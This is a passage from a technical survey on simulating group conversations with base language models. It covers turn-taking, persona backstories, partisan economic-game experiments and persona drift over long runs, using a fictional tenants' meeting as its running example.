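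The evidence on how well models predict the next speaker is mixed and comes from conversations between people. In *Multi-Party Chat*, Wei, Shuster and colleagues (2023) collected nearly 11,000 three-person conversations in which crowdworkers played fantasy characters, and trained several models to predict the next speaker. The best model was right 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When it could also see the next line, it identified the speaker 85% of the time. The characters were evidently distinct enough to recognize from their lines, but it was harder to predict which one would speak next.

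*An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025) reports another test with three speakers, in which GPT-4o picked the right one of the two possible next speakers 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Fukuda and colleagues had more success with four-person meetings, where models that read only the transcript outperformed human judges who had audio and video. The judges scored about 60% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but they were not native English speakers and covered only two of the ten meetings. The earlier conversation was critical to the models' predictions. Both people and models did worst in stretches where the speaker changed often and everyone took part about equally.

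None of these studies read label probabilities from an untuned base model, so they show only that a transcript can contain usable information about who speaks next. A simulation also has a different goal, because a real meeting could have gone several ways and the program needs realistic probabilities more than a correct guess about one recording.

Another problem is that frequent speakers tend to speak even more often. *MPCEval* (2026), a benchmark for generated group conversations, treats having spoken recently as a sign that someone will speak again, even if nobody has addressed them. A base model has probably learned this pattern from human transcripts. In a simulation, though, the model's own output determines who spoke recently, so a character who gets a few extra turns by chance can end up speaking more and more.

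Suppose the four tenants are identical and have each spoken once, and from then on each one's chance of speaking next equals their share of the turns so far. In a long meeting, the most talkative tenant ends up with 52% of the turns on average and the quietest with 6%. The effect is probably weaker in a base model, because the content of the conversation also influences who speaks.

Participation in real meetings is also uneven, so forcing everyone to speak equally would be wrong. A better approach is to run the same meeting many times and see who dominates. If Reyes dominates nearly every run, her role as chair is a likely reason, but if a different tenant dominates each time, the cause is probably feedback from earlier turns. If participation is clearly more uneven than in recordings of comparable meetings, the program can reduce the weight of speaker labels that have appeared often in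 recent turns.

When each agent has a separate document, the program can read the label probabilities from a public record of the meeting. Alternatively, it can read the probability of Reyes's label from Reyes's document, Abbott's from Abbott's, and so on, and treat the results as bids to speak. The second method lets private information affect who speaks. For example, Reyes may be slower to speak when the heating comes up if her document contains the landlord's offer.

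### Silence, interruption and ending

When Reyes asks who will sign a letter to the landlord and nobody speaks, everyone in the room learns something, because silence after a question is more noticeable than an ordinary pause. A program that always picks a speaker cannot produce this silence. Bian and colleagues' agents could pass, but the program left passes out of the chat history, so the other agents could not react to them.

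One solution is to treat silence as another label. The program reads the probability of "[Silence.]" along with the probability of each name, and if it draws "[Silence.]", it adds that line to the transcript. Transcribers often leave out pauses, so a base model will probably predict too few of them unless the sample lines include some.

Wei and colleagues found that having each agent decide separately whether to speak did not work well. They trained a model to produce either a character's next line or a special silence token, ran it once for each of the three characters, and chose the character least likely to stay silent. This picked the right speaker about 36% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model of the same size that wrote the next speaker's name followed by the line reached 49.5%. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to errors accumulating over three separate decisions.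 Silence also made up two thirds of the training examples, and they had to drop 90% of the silent examples to get their best result. In live chats, they needed further rules for when several characters spoke at once or none did.

The loop lets everyone finish, so it must be changed to allow interruptions. The program can read the label probabilities at the end of each sentence instead of at the end of the turn. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson held that the speaker can change at points where a turn could be complete, and the end of a sentence is a rough substitute for such a point. If another tenant's label comes up, the program discards the rest of Oduya's speech from every document, including his own, because he may otherwise refer later to things nobody heard him say. This method cannot interrupt him mid-sentence, but the model may write broken-off lines itself if some of the sample lines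 break off with a dash.

Manning and colleagues argue that no universal rule exists for when to end a conversation. They compare the problem to the halting problem in computer science, which is to determine whether any given program will ever finish. After each statement, their system shows the transcript to a separate model and asks whether the conversation should continue, up to a limit of twenty statements. Bian and colleagues used only a cap, which ranged from 30 utterances for small groups to 150 for groups of 32.

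The program can also let the transcript end on its own, either by including "[Recording ends.]" among the possible next lines or by waiting for Reyes to adjourn the meeting. A cap is still a sensible safeguard, but the researcher should report separately how many runs reached it, because the tenants in those runs may have been about to agree or to walk out. If the program forces the transcript past its natural end, the model will probably write a string of goodbyes or begin the transcript of the next month's meeting.

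### Mixed group chats on Discord

Some hobbyists and independent researchers have put base models and assistant-tuned models into the same group chats on Discord, a messaging platform. *Act I*, a 2024 Manifund funding appeal, describes one such community. Its organizer, who goes by ampdot, reports roughly 20 to 30 human participants and enough bots to reach Discord's limit of 50. Claude and Gemini took part under their own names, and another bot ran on the assistant-tuned Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the other characters ran on the base version of that model, including one modeled on the French scientist François Arago.

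Act I had no fixed speaking order. Bots could reply at the same time, start conversations, and drop in and out. Two bots could therefore answer the same message without having seen each other's replies, as people often do in busy text chats. Each channel kept its own history. People were always involved, typically three or four on a given day, and ampdot says that no conversations between AIs ran unattended. Act I therefore cannot show whether base-model characters would keep a conversation going, or end it sensibly, by themselves.

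Ampdot also reports that some base-model characters picked up Claude 3.5 Sonnet's habit of refusing requests. This is expected under the mixture account, since several recent refusals make another more likely, whoever speaks next. On another occasion, Arago called on Claude 3 Opus to help the assistant-tuned Llama bot become coherent again, in effect choosing the next speaker. These are a practitioner's anecdotes, without counts or controlled comparisons, but they are still a reason to keep assistant-tuned speakers out of a transcript meant to represent ordinary people.

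Assistant-tuned models also fit awkwardly into group chats because their chat templates usually have only two speaking roles, user and assistant, and many templates require them to alternate. If an assistant-tuned model plays Reyes, her lines go under "assistant" and everyone else's go under "user". When the other three tenants speak before she does, the program has to merge their lines into one user turn and put their names in the text. If Reyes speaks twice in a row, the program has to merge her two lines or invent a user message between them.

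A program can handle all this formatting, but assistant tuning has also trained the model to reply after a user turn. The model may therefore have Reyes speak when she would have kept quiet, or answer three neighbors as though they were one person. Nonomura and Mori point out that chat systems in general cannot start a conversation or stay quiet while others talk, because the user's message triggers the reply.

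*ChapterX*, Anima Labs' software for running language models in Discord chats, supports the usual two-role chat format but also has a mode that presents the conversation as a single transcript. Each message in the transcript starts with the speaker's name and a colon, and the model continues from its own name. An assistant-tuned model then receives the same kind of document as a base model, although it still has the habits it learned in tuning.

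## Giving each agent a persona

So far, the model has little information about Femi Oduya beyond his name and apartment number. Adding the obvious list of traits, such as male, 34, a college graduate and earning $45,000 a year, would still leave a description that fits a great many people. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, described survey respondents by gender (two options), race (four), age (four), education (six) and income (nine), which makes 1,728 combinations. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so the average combination covers about 150,000 of them.

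On the mixture account, two runs from the same list can produce different versions of Oduya. In one run, he has a daughter with asthma and wants the heat fixed tonight. In another, he lives alone, works nights and has barely noticed the cold.

To keep Oduya the same person, the program has to keep in the context every trait he reveals, as Kang and colleagues recommend. Within one meeting this happens automatically, because his remark about his daughter stays in the transcript. A new document, such as the December meeting or a letter to the landlord, starts without that transcript. The program should keep a file on Oduya, add whatever he reveals, and put the file at the top of every new document written from his point of view. Two parallel runs meant to contain the same Oduya need the same file from the start.

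A backstory is a first-person life narrative placed before the dialogue to reduce how much the model has to invent later. The more detail it provides, the less the model has to invent.

### Life stories from a base model

Published autobiographies and oral histories are too few to represent a large population, and collecting new ones is expensive and raises privacy problems. In the 2024 study, Moon and colleagues instead had a base model write life stories, a method they call Anthology. The prompt was an interviewer's question, "Tell me about yourself", followed by a few simple questions about age, upbringing and what the person enjoys. They avoided academic wording because it makes the model more likely to answer as a highly educated person. They generated about 10,000 stories with OpenAI's davinci-002 at a temperature of 1.0.

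One narrator, now in their sixties, remembers breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk, and a mother who couldn't resist buying roses at 29 cents a stem when the family needed bread. The narrator wanted the bread but didn't dare protest. A trait list would have included this person's age and income but not these memories.

Because the prompt doesn't specify who is speaking, the researchers have to work out each narrator's demographics afterward. Moon and colleagues first had GPT-4o, an assistant-tuned model, look for explicit statements of age, income and education. For any of these it didn't find, and for race, gender and party, they put a survey question after the story and sampled 40 answers from Llama 3. If 30 of the 40 answers are "Democrat", the narrator counts as a Democrat with probability 0.75. They counted sampled answers because the model often assigned very little probability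 to the listed options, the same problem as a low validity rate in the tenants' vote.

### Matching stories to people

A study of a particular population needs stories that fit its members. Let person i have the traits tᵢ₁ … tᵢₖ, such as an age group and a party, and let dⱼₗ be the uncertain value of trait l for the narrator of story j. The matching weight is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the person's traits:

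w(i, j) = P(dⱼ₁ = tᵢ₁) × … × P(dⱼₖ = tᵢₖ)

Suppose a researcher has two stories and wants to represent two real tenants, a Democrat and a Republican, both over 65. The narrator of story A is over 65 with probability 0.9, a Democrat with probability 0.6 and a Republican with probability 0.4. The narrator of story B is over 65 with probability 0.5, a Democrat with probability 0.7 and a Republican with probability 0.3.

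| Tenant | Weight for story A | Weight for story B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat over 65 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| Republican over 65 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |

Greedy matching gives each tenant the story with the highest weight for that tenant, so both get story A. One-to-one matching uses each story at most once and maximizes the total weight. It gives story B to the Democrat and story A to the Republican, for a total of 0.71, because the opposite assignment totals 0.69.

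Greedy matching usually did slightly better than one-to-one matching in Moon and colleagues' survey tests, where the simulated people never met. One-to-one matching seems safer in an agent society, because greedy matching can give two neighbors the same childhood, and they might well discover this when they talk.

After matching, the program adds the real person's traits to the end of the story. Story A now ends with a line identifying its narrator as a Republican, although the rest of the story suggests a Democrat. A bad match can produce a persona that contradicts itself, which is a reason to generate far more stories than the simulation needs.

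Moon and colleagues tested the personas on questions from three Pew Research Center surveys. They compared the stories with two simpler prompts that contain only traits. The QA prompt presents the traits as questions and answers, and the Bio prompt puts them in a short first-person description, with sentences such as "My age is 65+." They also tried having an assistant-tuned version of Mixtral write a life story to fit each respondent's traits.

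The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the distributions of simulated and real answers. This measures how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to turn it into the other, so lower is better. The davinci-002 stories are the greedily matched ones.

| Base model answering | Persona | Food and medicine | Politics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | QA | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
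| | Bio | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| | Made-to-order stories | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 |
| | davinci-002 stories | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | QA | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| | Bio | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| | Made-to-order stories | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
| | davinci-002 stories | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two random halves of the human sample | | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, the davinci-002 stories did best on all three surveys. With Mixtral, they did worse than the Bio prompt on two surveys and worse than the made-to-order stories on all three. These results weakly support using stories written by a base model over other stories, especially since the made-to-order ones read like an assistant's work. The published example of a made-to-order story describes a retired academic who is grateful for his blessings and photographs landscapes on weekends.

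Matching mattered about as much as the stories did. On the food and medicine survey, when Moon and colleagues gave Llama randomly chosen stories instead of matched ones, the distance rose from 0.227 to 0.270, which was worse than with either trait prompt. Model size mattered more. The much smaller Llama-3-8B had a distance of 0.416 with greedy matching. The fit was also closer for people under 50 (0.200) than for those 65 and over (0.303).

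### Longer stories by interview

A single open question rarely produces a long story, so *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) interviews the model with ten questions from the American Voices Project, an oral history collection. The interviewer asks for the narrator's life story and a crossroads in it, then asks about friends, neighborhood, daily routine, politics, race, health, vaccination and mental health. Each answer stays in the prompt for all later questions, so the procedure automatically follows the rule about adding new traits.

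Three base models, sampled at a temperature of 1.0, produced about 40,000 backstories averaging 2,500 tokens each. An assistant-tuned model checked each answer, and the program resampled any that contradicted the story or broke the interview format.

The longer interviews were meant to achieve what the paper calls deep binding, in which the model answers as a member of a group would rather than as outsiders imagine a member would. One test used a survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on qualities such as honesty and intelligence. Among real respondents, a party's own members rated it about 1.6 points higher than its opponents did. With Mixtral, personas with the short Anthology stories produced gaps of 0.71 for the Democratic Party and 0.60 for the Republican Party, and the interviews raised these to 1.26 and 1.32. With Mistral Small, the gaps rose much less, from about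 1.0 to between 1.0 and 1.1. With two Qwen models, the short stories came closer to the human gap for one of the parties.

Kang and colleagues also varied the interviews, using Mistral Small and a survey about how partisans think the other side sees them. Asking ten questions instead of one lengthened the average story from about 600 words to 2,100 and brought the survey answers closer to those of real people. Having more stories to choose from also brought them closer. Rejecting inconsistent answers reduced the Wasserstein distance by 41% for Democratic personas and 54% for Republican ones.

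The narrators are younger and more educated than American adults overall. About 32% are under 30, compared with 18% of adults in the US census figures Kang and colleagues cite, and 22% have no education beyond high school, compared with 38%. An agent society built from randomly chosen stories would have the same skew, so matching is still necessary.

In a simulated meeting, each tenant's backstory belongs in that tenant's own document. A shared transcript would need all four backstories, about 10,000 tokens, and Abbott's mental health history would be in the model's context when it wrote Kowalczyk's lines. Within each document, headings can mark the change from interview to meeting. If the first part is headed "Interview with Joyce Abbott, October 2017" and the second has the meeting's heading, the whole document resembles a researcher's file on one tenant. The label "ABBOTT:" in both parts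 shows that the same person is speaking. No one has tested this layout, but it follows from the way base models use context.

### Partisan favoritism in two money games

Most tests of backstories measure opinions. In their January 2026 study, Moon and colleagues used two standard games from behavioral economics to test whether the interview backstories could also reproduce choices about money.

In the Dictator Game, a player receives $10 and decides how much to give a partner. In the Trust Game, whatever the player sends is tripled, and the partner can then return some of it, so the decision also depends on how much the player expects back. The player learns only the partner's party, Democrat or Republican. The partisan gap is the average amount players give members of their own party minus the average they give members of the other party.

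Moon and colleagues had data from four experiments with people. Iyengar and Westwood ran a Dictator Game in 2014, Carlin and Love ran a Trust Game in 2015 with raffle tickets in place of dollars, and Whitt and colleagues ran both games in 2019. Moon and colleagues matched each participant one-to-one with a backstory, then gave the simulated players the original instructions.

The experiments ran three base models with four kinds of persona. QA and Bio worked as they did in the survey tests, Portray gave the same traits in the second person ("You are a Republican"), and DeepBind used the interview backstory. Every prompt also included the year of the original experiment. A further step, consistency filtering, repeated the player's identity and party and removed implausible responses.

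The table gives the partisan gap for each game, party and model, with the human gap in the last column.

| Game and players | Model | QA | Bio | Portray | DeepBind | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator 2014, Democrats | Mistral Small 24B | 0.79 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.26 | 1.04 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| | Qwen-2.5 72B | 1.66 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Dictator 2014, Republicans | Mistral Small 24B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
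| | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| | Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Dictator 2019, Democrats | Mistral Small 24B | 2.21 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.60 | 2.46 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 2.15 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 2.62 | 2.46 |
| | Qwen-2.5 72B | 2.14 | 1.83 | 1.77 | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Dictator 2019, Republicans | Mistral Small 24B | 1.71 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 2.16 | 2.33 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 1.87 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 2.37 | 2.33 |
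| | Qwen-2.5 72B | 1.60 | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.87 | 2.33 |
| Trust 2015, Democrats | Mistral Small 24B | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 1.07 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| | Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Trust 2015, Republicans | Mistral Small 24B | 1.17 | 0.43 | 1.14 | 1.37 | 1.22 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.99 | 1.41 | 0.86 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| | Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.22 |
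| Trust 2019, Democrats | Mistral Small 24B | 1.19 | 2.20 | 1.86 | 1.49 | 2.11 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 1.92 | 2.21 | 1.41 | 2.15 | 2.11 |
| | Qwen-2.5 72B | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 2.11 |
| Trust 2019, Republicans | Mistral Small 24B | 1.06 | 1.28 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| | Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.65 | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.76 |

Backstories came closest to the human gap in 21 of the 24 comparisons. Their average error was 0.17, compared with about 0.5 for each of the simpler prompts. The simpler prompts did especially badly on Republicans in 2014, producing gaps of 0.11 to 0.30 when the gap among real Republicans was 0.65.

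Another method came closer to the human result than the backstories in three cases, all with Mistral Small. QA was closer for Democrats in the 2014 Dictator Game (0.79, against 0.86 for backstories and 0.66 for people) and for Republicans in the 2015 Trust Game (1.17, against 1.37 for backstories and 1.22 for people). Portray was also closer than the backstories in both cases. The backstories were furthest off for Democrats in the 2019 Trust Game, where they gave 1.49, while Bio gave 2.20 and people gave 2.11.

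A simulation can also reproduce the gap between how people treat two groups while getting the amounts wrong. In the 2014 Dictator Game, Mistral Small's simulated Republicans gave $3.95 to fellow Republicans and $3.38 to Democrats, while real Republicans gave $3.21 and $2.56. The simulated players favored their own party by about as much as real people did, but they gave more to both parties.

The agents in this study never interacted with one another. Each made an isolated choice about a partner identified only by party, got no reply, and didn't see what other agents had done. Even in the Trust Game, the study measured only the amount sent. The results support using backstories to set up the members of a society, but they don't show how those members would treat one another over a hundred turns. Kang and colleagues' 2025 paper lists the loss of a persona during interaction as an open problem.

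### Dating the scene

Moon and colleagues set the year by having an interviewer ask, "What year is it?" and writing the answer into the prompt themselves. The model then continues as someone who has just said it is 2014. The tenants' transcript already has a date in its heading, but this method also works in a private document without a heading.

They tested this step and consistency filtering separately, using Mistral Small with backstories. The table gives the partisan gap averaged over the two parties.

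| Prompt | Dictator 2014 | Dictator 2019 | Trust 2015 | Trust 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.04 | 1.12 |
| Consistency only | 0.41 | 1.62 | 0.33 | 1.39 |
| Date only | 0.14 | 1.25 | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| Both | 0.72 | 2.38 | 0.94 | 1.75 |
| People | 0.67 | 2.40 | 0.93 | 1.94 |

The two steps together brought the average close to the human figure in all four experiments. Moon and colleagues write that either step alone improved the Dictator Game results, but the date alone made the 2014 result worse and slightly worsened the 2019 Trust Game. The averages hide differences between the parties. In the 2019 Trust Game, adding both steps moved the Democratic gap from 1.68 to 1.49, further from the human 2.11. The Republican gap rose from 0.56 to 2.00, past the human 1.76. These tests used only one model, so it is uncertain whether dating a scene helps with other models.

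A date can also conflict with the backstory. One of the sample narrators was born in 2000, has a computer science degree and a business, and watches Disney+, which launched in November 2019. If the interviewer's question sets the year to 2014, this narrator is 14. Another narrator is 18, was born in March 1984, finished high school in 2003 and is in the second year of college, and these facts can't all be true in any year. The researcher should either state the year before generating the backstories or remove those that don't fit it. Moon and colleagues expect the method to work only for periods with plenty of dialogue in the training text, and they would not trust it for 1950.

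Setting the year independently also let Moon and colleagues investigate why partisan gaps were larger in 2019 than in the earlier experiments. Whitt and colleagues had suggested that Americans had become more partisan, but the experiments also differed in their instructions and in how they recruited people. For each game, Moon and colleagues simulated all eight combinations of year, instructions and participants. In the Dictator Game, switching to the 2019 instructions raised the average gap by 1.18, while changing the year raised it by 0.40 and changing the participants lowered it by 0.02. In the Trust Game, changing the instructions raised the gap by 0.41, changing the year by 0.16 and changing the participants by 0.27.

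The 2019 instructions end with a question about how much to send to the "REPUBLICAN" or "DEMOCRAT", in capitals. Moon and colleagues suggest that this late reminder made the players more partisan. It may have done the same to real people, but a language model could be more sensitive than a person to the last word of a prompt. Only two of the eight combinations for each game have human results for comparison, so the other six are predictions. In an agent society, the wording of a scene can matter more than the year in which it is set.

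### Borrowing a person's own words

Kang and colleagues argue in their September 2026 paper that a short sample of someone's own dialogue can bind a base model to that person, as a backstory can. If the researcher has a few of Abbott's remarks from an earlier meeting, the program can put them at the start of her document and let the model continue. As with Anthology, the researcher can add demographics later by asking the simulated Abbott about her age or education and putting the answers in her file.

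This method suits studies that begin with real conversations, such as forum threads or meeting records, and it takes far fewer tokens than an interview. It also gives the model an example of how the person talks to other people. A backstory, in which the narrator speaks to an interviewer in long paragraphs, is a poor guide to how that person would argue about a boiler. But a few angry lines about heating reveal little about Abbott's family, job or politics, so the model will invent these details when they come up.

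The evidence for binding by dialogue comes from single replies, in which base models continued human conversations more realistically than their assistant-tuned versions did. This shows that base models make better use of the sample, but it doesn't measure how much of the individual the sample captures. For now, a reasonable but untested approach is to combine a backstory for the person's history with a few lines of ordinary talk for their voice.

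### What a persona should not know

A backstory, however long, doesn't remove knowledge from the model. The model's training text includes Wikipedia and many books, so Oduya may quote the heating section of the housing code from memory, when most tenants would know only that the landlord has to do something. Kang and colleagues call this lack of knowledge "nescience" and consider it one of the hardest human characteristics to simulate. Simulating it is a particular problem in education research, where a simulated student has to fail in the way a real one would.

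Base models reproduce many common mistakes, false beliefs and faulty methods because people write them down. But according to Kang and colleagues, the models usually make these errors less often than real people do. Similarly, a 2017 date in a meeting's heading makes mentions of later events less likely, but the model still has the information.

Kang and colleagues are exploring the use of a second, assistant-tuned model as a supervisor. When the base model's reply depends on a particular fact, the supervisor estimates the probability that a person with the persona's background would know it, and accepts the reply with that probability. If the supervisor rejects the reply, the base model generates another with an added instruction not to use the fact. The group has not yet reported results.

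In an agent society, the addition should be part of the document, because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions. For example, Oduya could admit in his interview that he has never read his lease. The program should also draw at random only once whether he knows a given fact, when it first comes up, and add the answer to his file like any other trait. If one tenant in ten would know the housing code and the topic comes up 20 times, a new draw each time would give Oduya an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of quoting the code at least once.

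## Keeping agents in character over long runs

Oduya's file establishes his character at the start of the meeting. By the two-hundredth turn, about 8,000 tokens of dialogue separate his life story from his next line. He may no longer sound like himself, may sound like Abbott, or may make the same remark every time he speaks. The transcript may also have turned into a news article about the meeting, or stopped. These problems have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

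Persona drift is the gradual loss or change of an agent's character during a run. Researchers have measured it repeatedly in assistant-tuned models, but no one appears to have published measurements of it in base-model agents. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how base models process and repeat text.

### How a backstory loses influence

The simplest way for an agent to lose its backstory is for the document to outgrow the model's context window. If Oduya's document opens with a 2,500-token life story and a 300-token heading, and each turn adds 40 tokens, it will fill an 8,192-token window during turn 135. A program that makes room by deleting the oldest text will delete the account of his childhood first, without showing an error message.

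A backstory can also lose influence while it is still in the context window. To predict a token, the model gives each earlier token an attention weight, and the weights sum to one. If it weighed every token equally, the life story's share of the attention would fall from 89% to 23% after 200 turns, and the share of a 100-token list of traits would fall from 25% to about 1%.

Attention in real models is far from equal across tokens, but experiments show a similar decline. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave small pretrained models two different prompts, followed each with the same Wikipedia passage, and measured how much the model's internal states still differed. The difference shrank roughly as t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, the difference falls to a quarter with every tenfold increase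 in t. Beyond the first layers, it shrank more slowly in untrained networks of the same design, so training seems to speed up the decline.

The Wikipedia passages were unrelated to the prompts, whereas a meeting about heating keeps returning to things in Oduya's life. The measurements also stopped at about 2,000 tokens. Dilution may not be the whole explanation. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked Llama-2-7B's attention to its opening instructions and found that it stayed nearly constant within each turn but dropped from one turn to the next. Simple dilution would have produced a steady decline.

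Xiang argues that a prompt's lasting influence probably comes through the text written after it. A French prompt leads to French text, and that text keeps the model writing in French. If the same is true of personas, Oduya's own early lines are mainly what keep him in character. Researchers should therefore check the first 20 turns with particular care, because if he sounds generic there, he probably still will at turn 200.

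### How voices grow alike

A base model uses every speaker's lines in a transcript to infer what the next speaker is like. People who talk to one another in the training text tend to share a dialect, interests and a mood, so the way one tenant, Abbott, talks also changes the model's predictions for another tenant, Oduya. Giving each tenant a separate document keeps their private histories apart but doesn't prevent this, because each document still contains what the others said aloud.

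Real people adopt one another's phrasing, so some convergence among agents is realistic, but agents may overdo it. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compared simulated conversations with human ones and found that the agents often resembled one another in style more than the humans did, while their content was more scattered.

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) measured how similar replies were in a simulated technology forum where agents saw only the last three turns. It used an entropy score that is lower when two replies are more alike. The score rose from 0.272 for replies one turn apart to 0.287 for replies three turns apart, then leveled off. The differences are small, but they suggest that the agents were copying the turns they could see and had not changed permanently.

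Different models can also influence each other's style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between pairs of assistant-tuned models. Claude Haiku drew its partners toward its own style, including its habit of commenting on the discussion, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. If a simulation mixes models to give its agents distinct voices, the agents may therefore still converge on the style of the most influential model.

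### How repetition feeds itself

A language model is more likely to produce a phrase that has already appeared in its context, and each repetition raises the probability further. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) showed this in OPT, a family of pretrained models with up to 30 billion parameters, and found that a single repeated token is enough to start the effect. Abbott's "Nothing. Nothing." in the sample lines is good dialogue, but it carries some risk of making the model repeat itself.

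*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that repeating a sentence raises its probability most when the model already gave it a high probability. A common phrase like "I'm just saying" is therefore more likely to start a loop than an unusual remark about the boiler. According to *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), models also fall back on repetition when they are uncertain what comes next, and smaller models do so more often. When a simulated meeting has nothing left to discuss, the model has little to continue from except earlier dialogue.

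The closest thing to a long run of base-model agents is an experiment with pairs of models. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had the base versions of Mistral Nemo and Llama-2-13B continue each other's text for 25 turns, with two replies per turn, starting from 50 different sentences. The models became repetitive in 35 of the 50 runs. One conversation began with train stations at night, moved to coffee shops and ended as a list of local places the writer likes to go, including the pharmacy and the post office.

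If the risk had been the same at every reply, 35 failures in 50 runs would correspond to about 2.4% per reply. A simulation with a well-built transcript should fail less often than these runs did. The models had no personas, and each received only the other's last output, at most 50 tokens, so a repeated phrase could fill the next model's entire input. The temperature of 0.7 probably also made repetition more likely.

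### Changes of genre, and what rare faults add up to

Some of the runs that escaped repetition in Maiti and colleagues' experiment jumped to code, lists or numerical data. Pretraining text has many such jumps because a web page may contain a conversation, then an advertisement, then a comment form. Documents in that text also end, so a model trained on many meeting transcripts will eventually predict an ending.

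The genre a run drifts into probably depends on the model. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) found that, given almost no prompt, GPT-OSS, an assistant-tuned family, wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, while Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice questions. A plausible newspaper paragraph about Hollis Court is harder to spot than a quiz in the middle of a tenants' meeting.

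The length of the training documents makes this worse. Kang and colleagues point out that most dialogue in the training text is short or asynchronous, like a forum thread that people visit over several days. Some transcripts are much longer, such as the court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions that Merrill and Srivastava (2025) transcribed from video in *Point of Order*, which average about 12,000 to 19,000 words each, but these events last only hours. The records that follow a person over months or years are mostly diaries and journals, so a base model has been trained on far more examples of gradual personal change in diaries than in dialogue.

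Even a low fault rate is serious over a long run. If each turn has an independent 2% chance of leaving the genre, the probability that a run of n turns never leaves it is 0.98ⁿ. The 2% is an assumption, since no one seems to have measured the rate for base-model societies.

| Turns | Expected faults | Chance of a clean run | Fault rate per turn needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.05% |
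| 100 | 2 | 13% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 20 | about 2 in a billion | 0.01% |

The table's figures are optimistic because they assume faults are independent, when in fact each fault becomes part of the context for the next turn. Suppose the fault rate is still 2% after a normal turn but 90% after a faulty one, because a transcript that has just turned into HTML will probably continue as HTML. In the long run, the share of faulty turns is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or one in six. A run of 1,000 turns would have around 165 faulty turns instead of 20. Catching a fault before it enters the transcript therefore also prevents the faults that would probably follow it.

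### Moving the persona closer to the open line

One way to counter persona drift is to repeat the agent's backstory during the run. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested this on four assistant-tuned models playing a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns and had models rate the student's symptoms after every fourth turn. Restating the full persona reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. They found no clear difference between intervening on a schedule and intervening only when the program detected drift.

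A third method reduced drift by 87%. A monitoring model compared the student's recent behavior with the first four turns and wrote a short instruction about whatever had changed. This probably worked because an instruction like "you have stopped losing your train of thought" is more useful than another copy of the whole persona. The drawback for social simulation is that the method holds agents to how they behaved at the start, so it would count a tenant calming down after an apology as drift.

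With a base model, the program could insert a transcriber's note, such as "[Mr. Oduya, 2D, whose daughter has asthma.]", a few lines above the open label. It should then remove the note after the character's turn, as Leins and colleagues did with their reminders. If the notes stay, the model will probably treat them as part of the transcript's format and start writing its own.

Moving text around also makes the program reprocess everything below it. Keeping a 150-token note five lines above the open line means reprocessing about 350 tokens each turn, or 70,000 over a 200-turn meeting. Xiang instead raised the models' attention to the prompt directly. This made them follow instructions better, but also echo them.

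A rolling window keeps the backstory and the most recent turns and drops the middle. This prevents overflow and, judging by the forum experiment, limits how far the agents' voices can merge. But agents also forget commitments made in the dropped turns, such as Oduya's promise to call the city. In a very short window, a repeated phrase also takes up a larger share of the text, which probably happened with Maiti and colleagues' models.

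A larger context window doesn't fully solve the problem. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that once the input exceeds half the window, models lose much of their advantage in using material from the beginning, where a backstory normally sits. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues asked assistant-tuned models to predict what users of a video platform would do next. Histories longer than about 32,000 tokens didn't necessarily improve the predictions.

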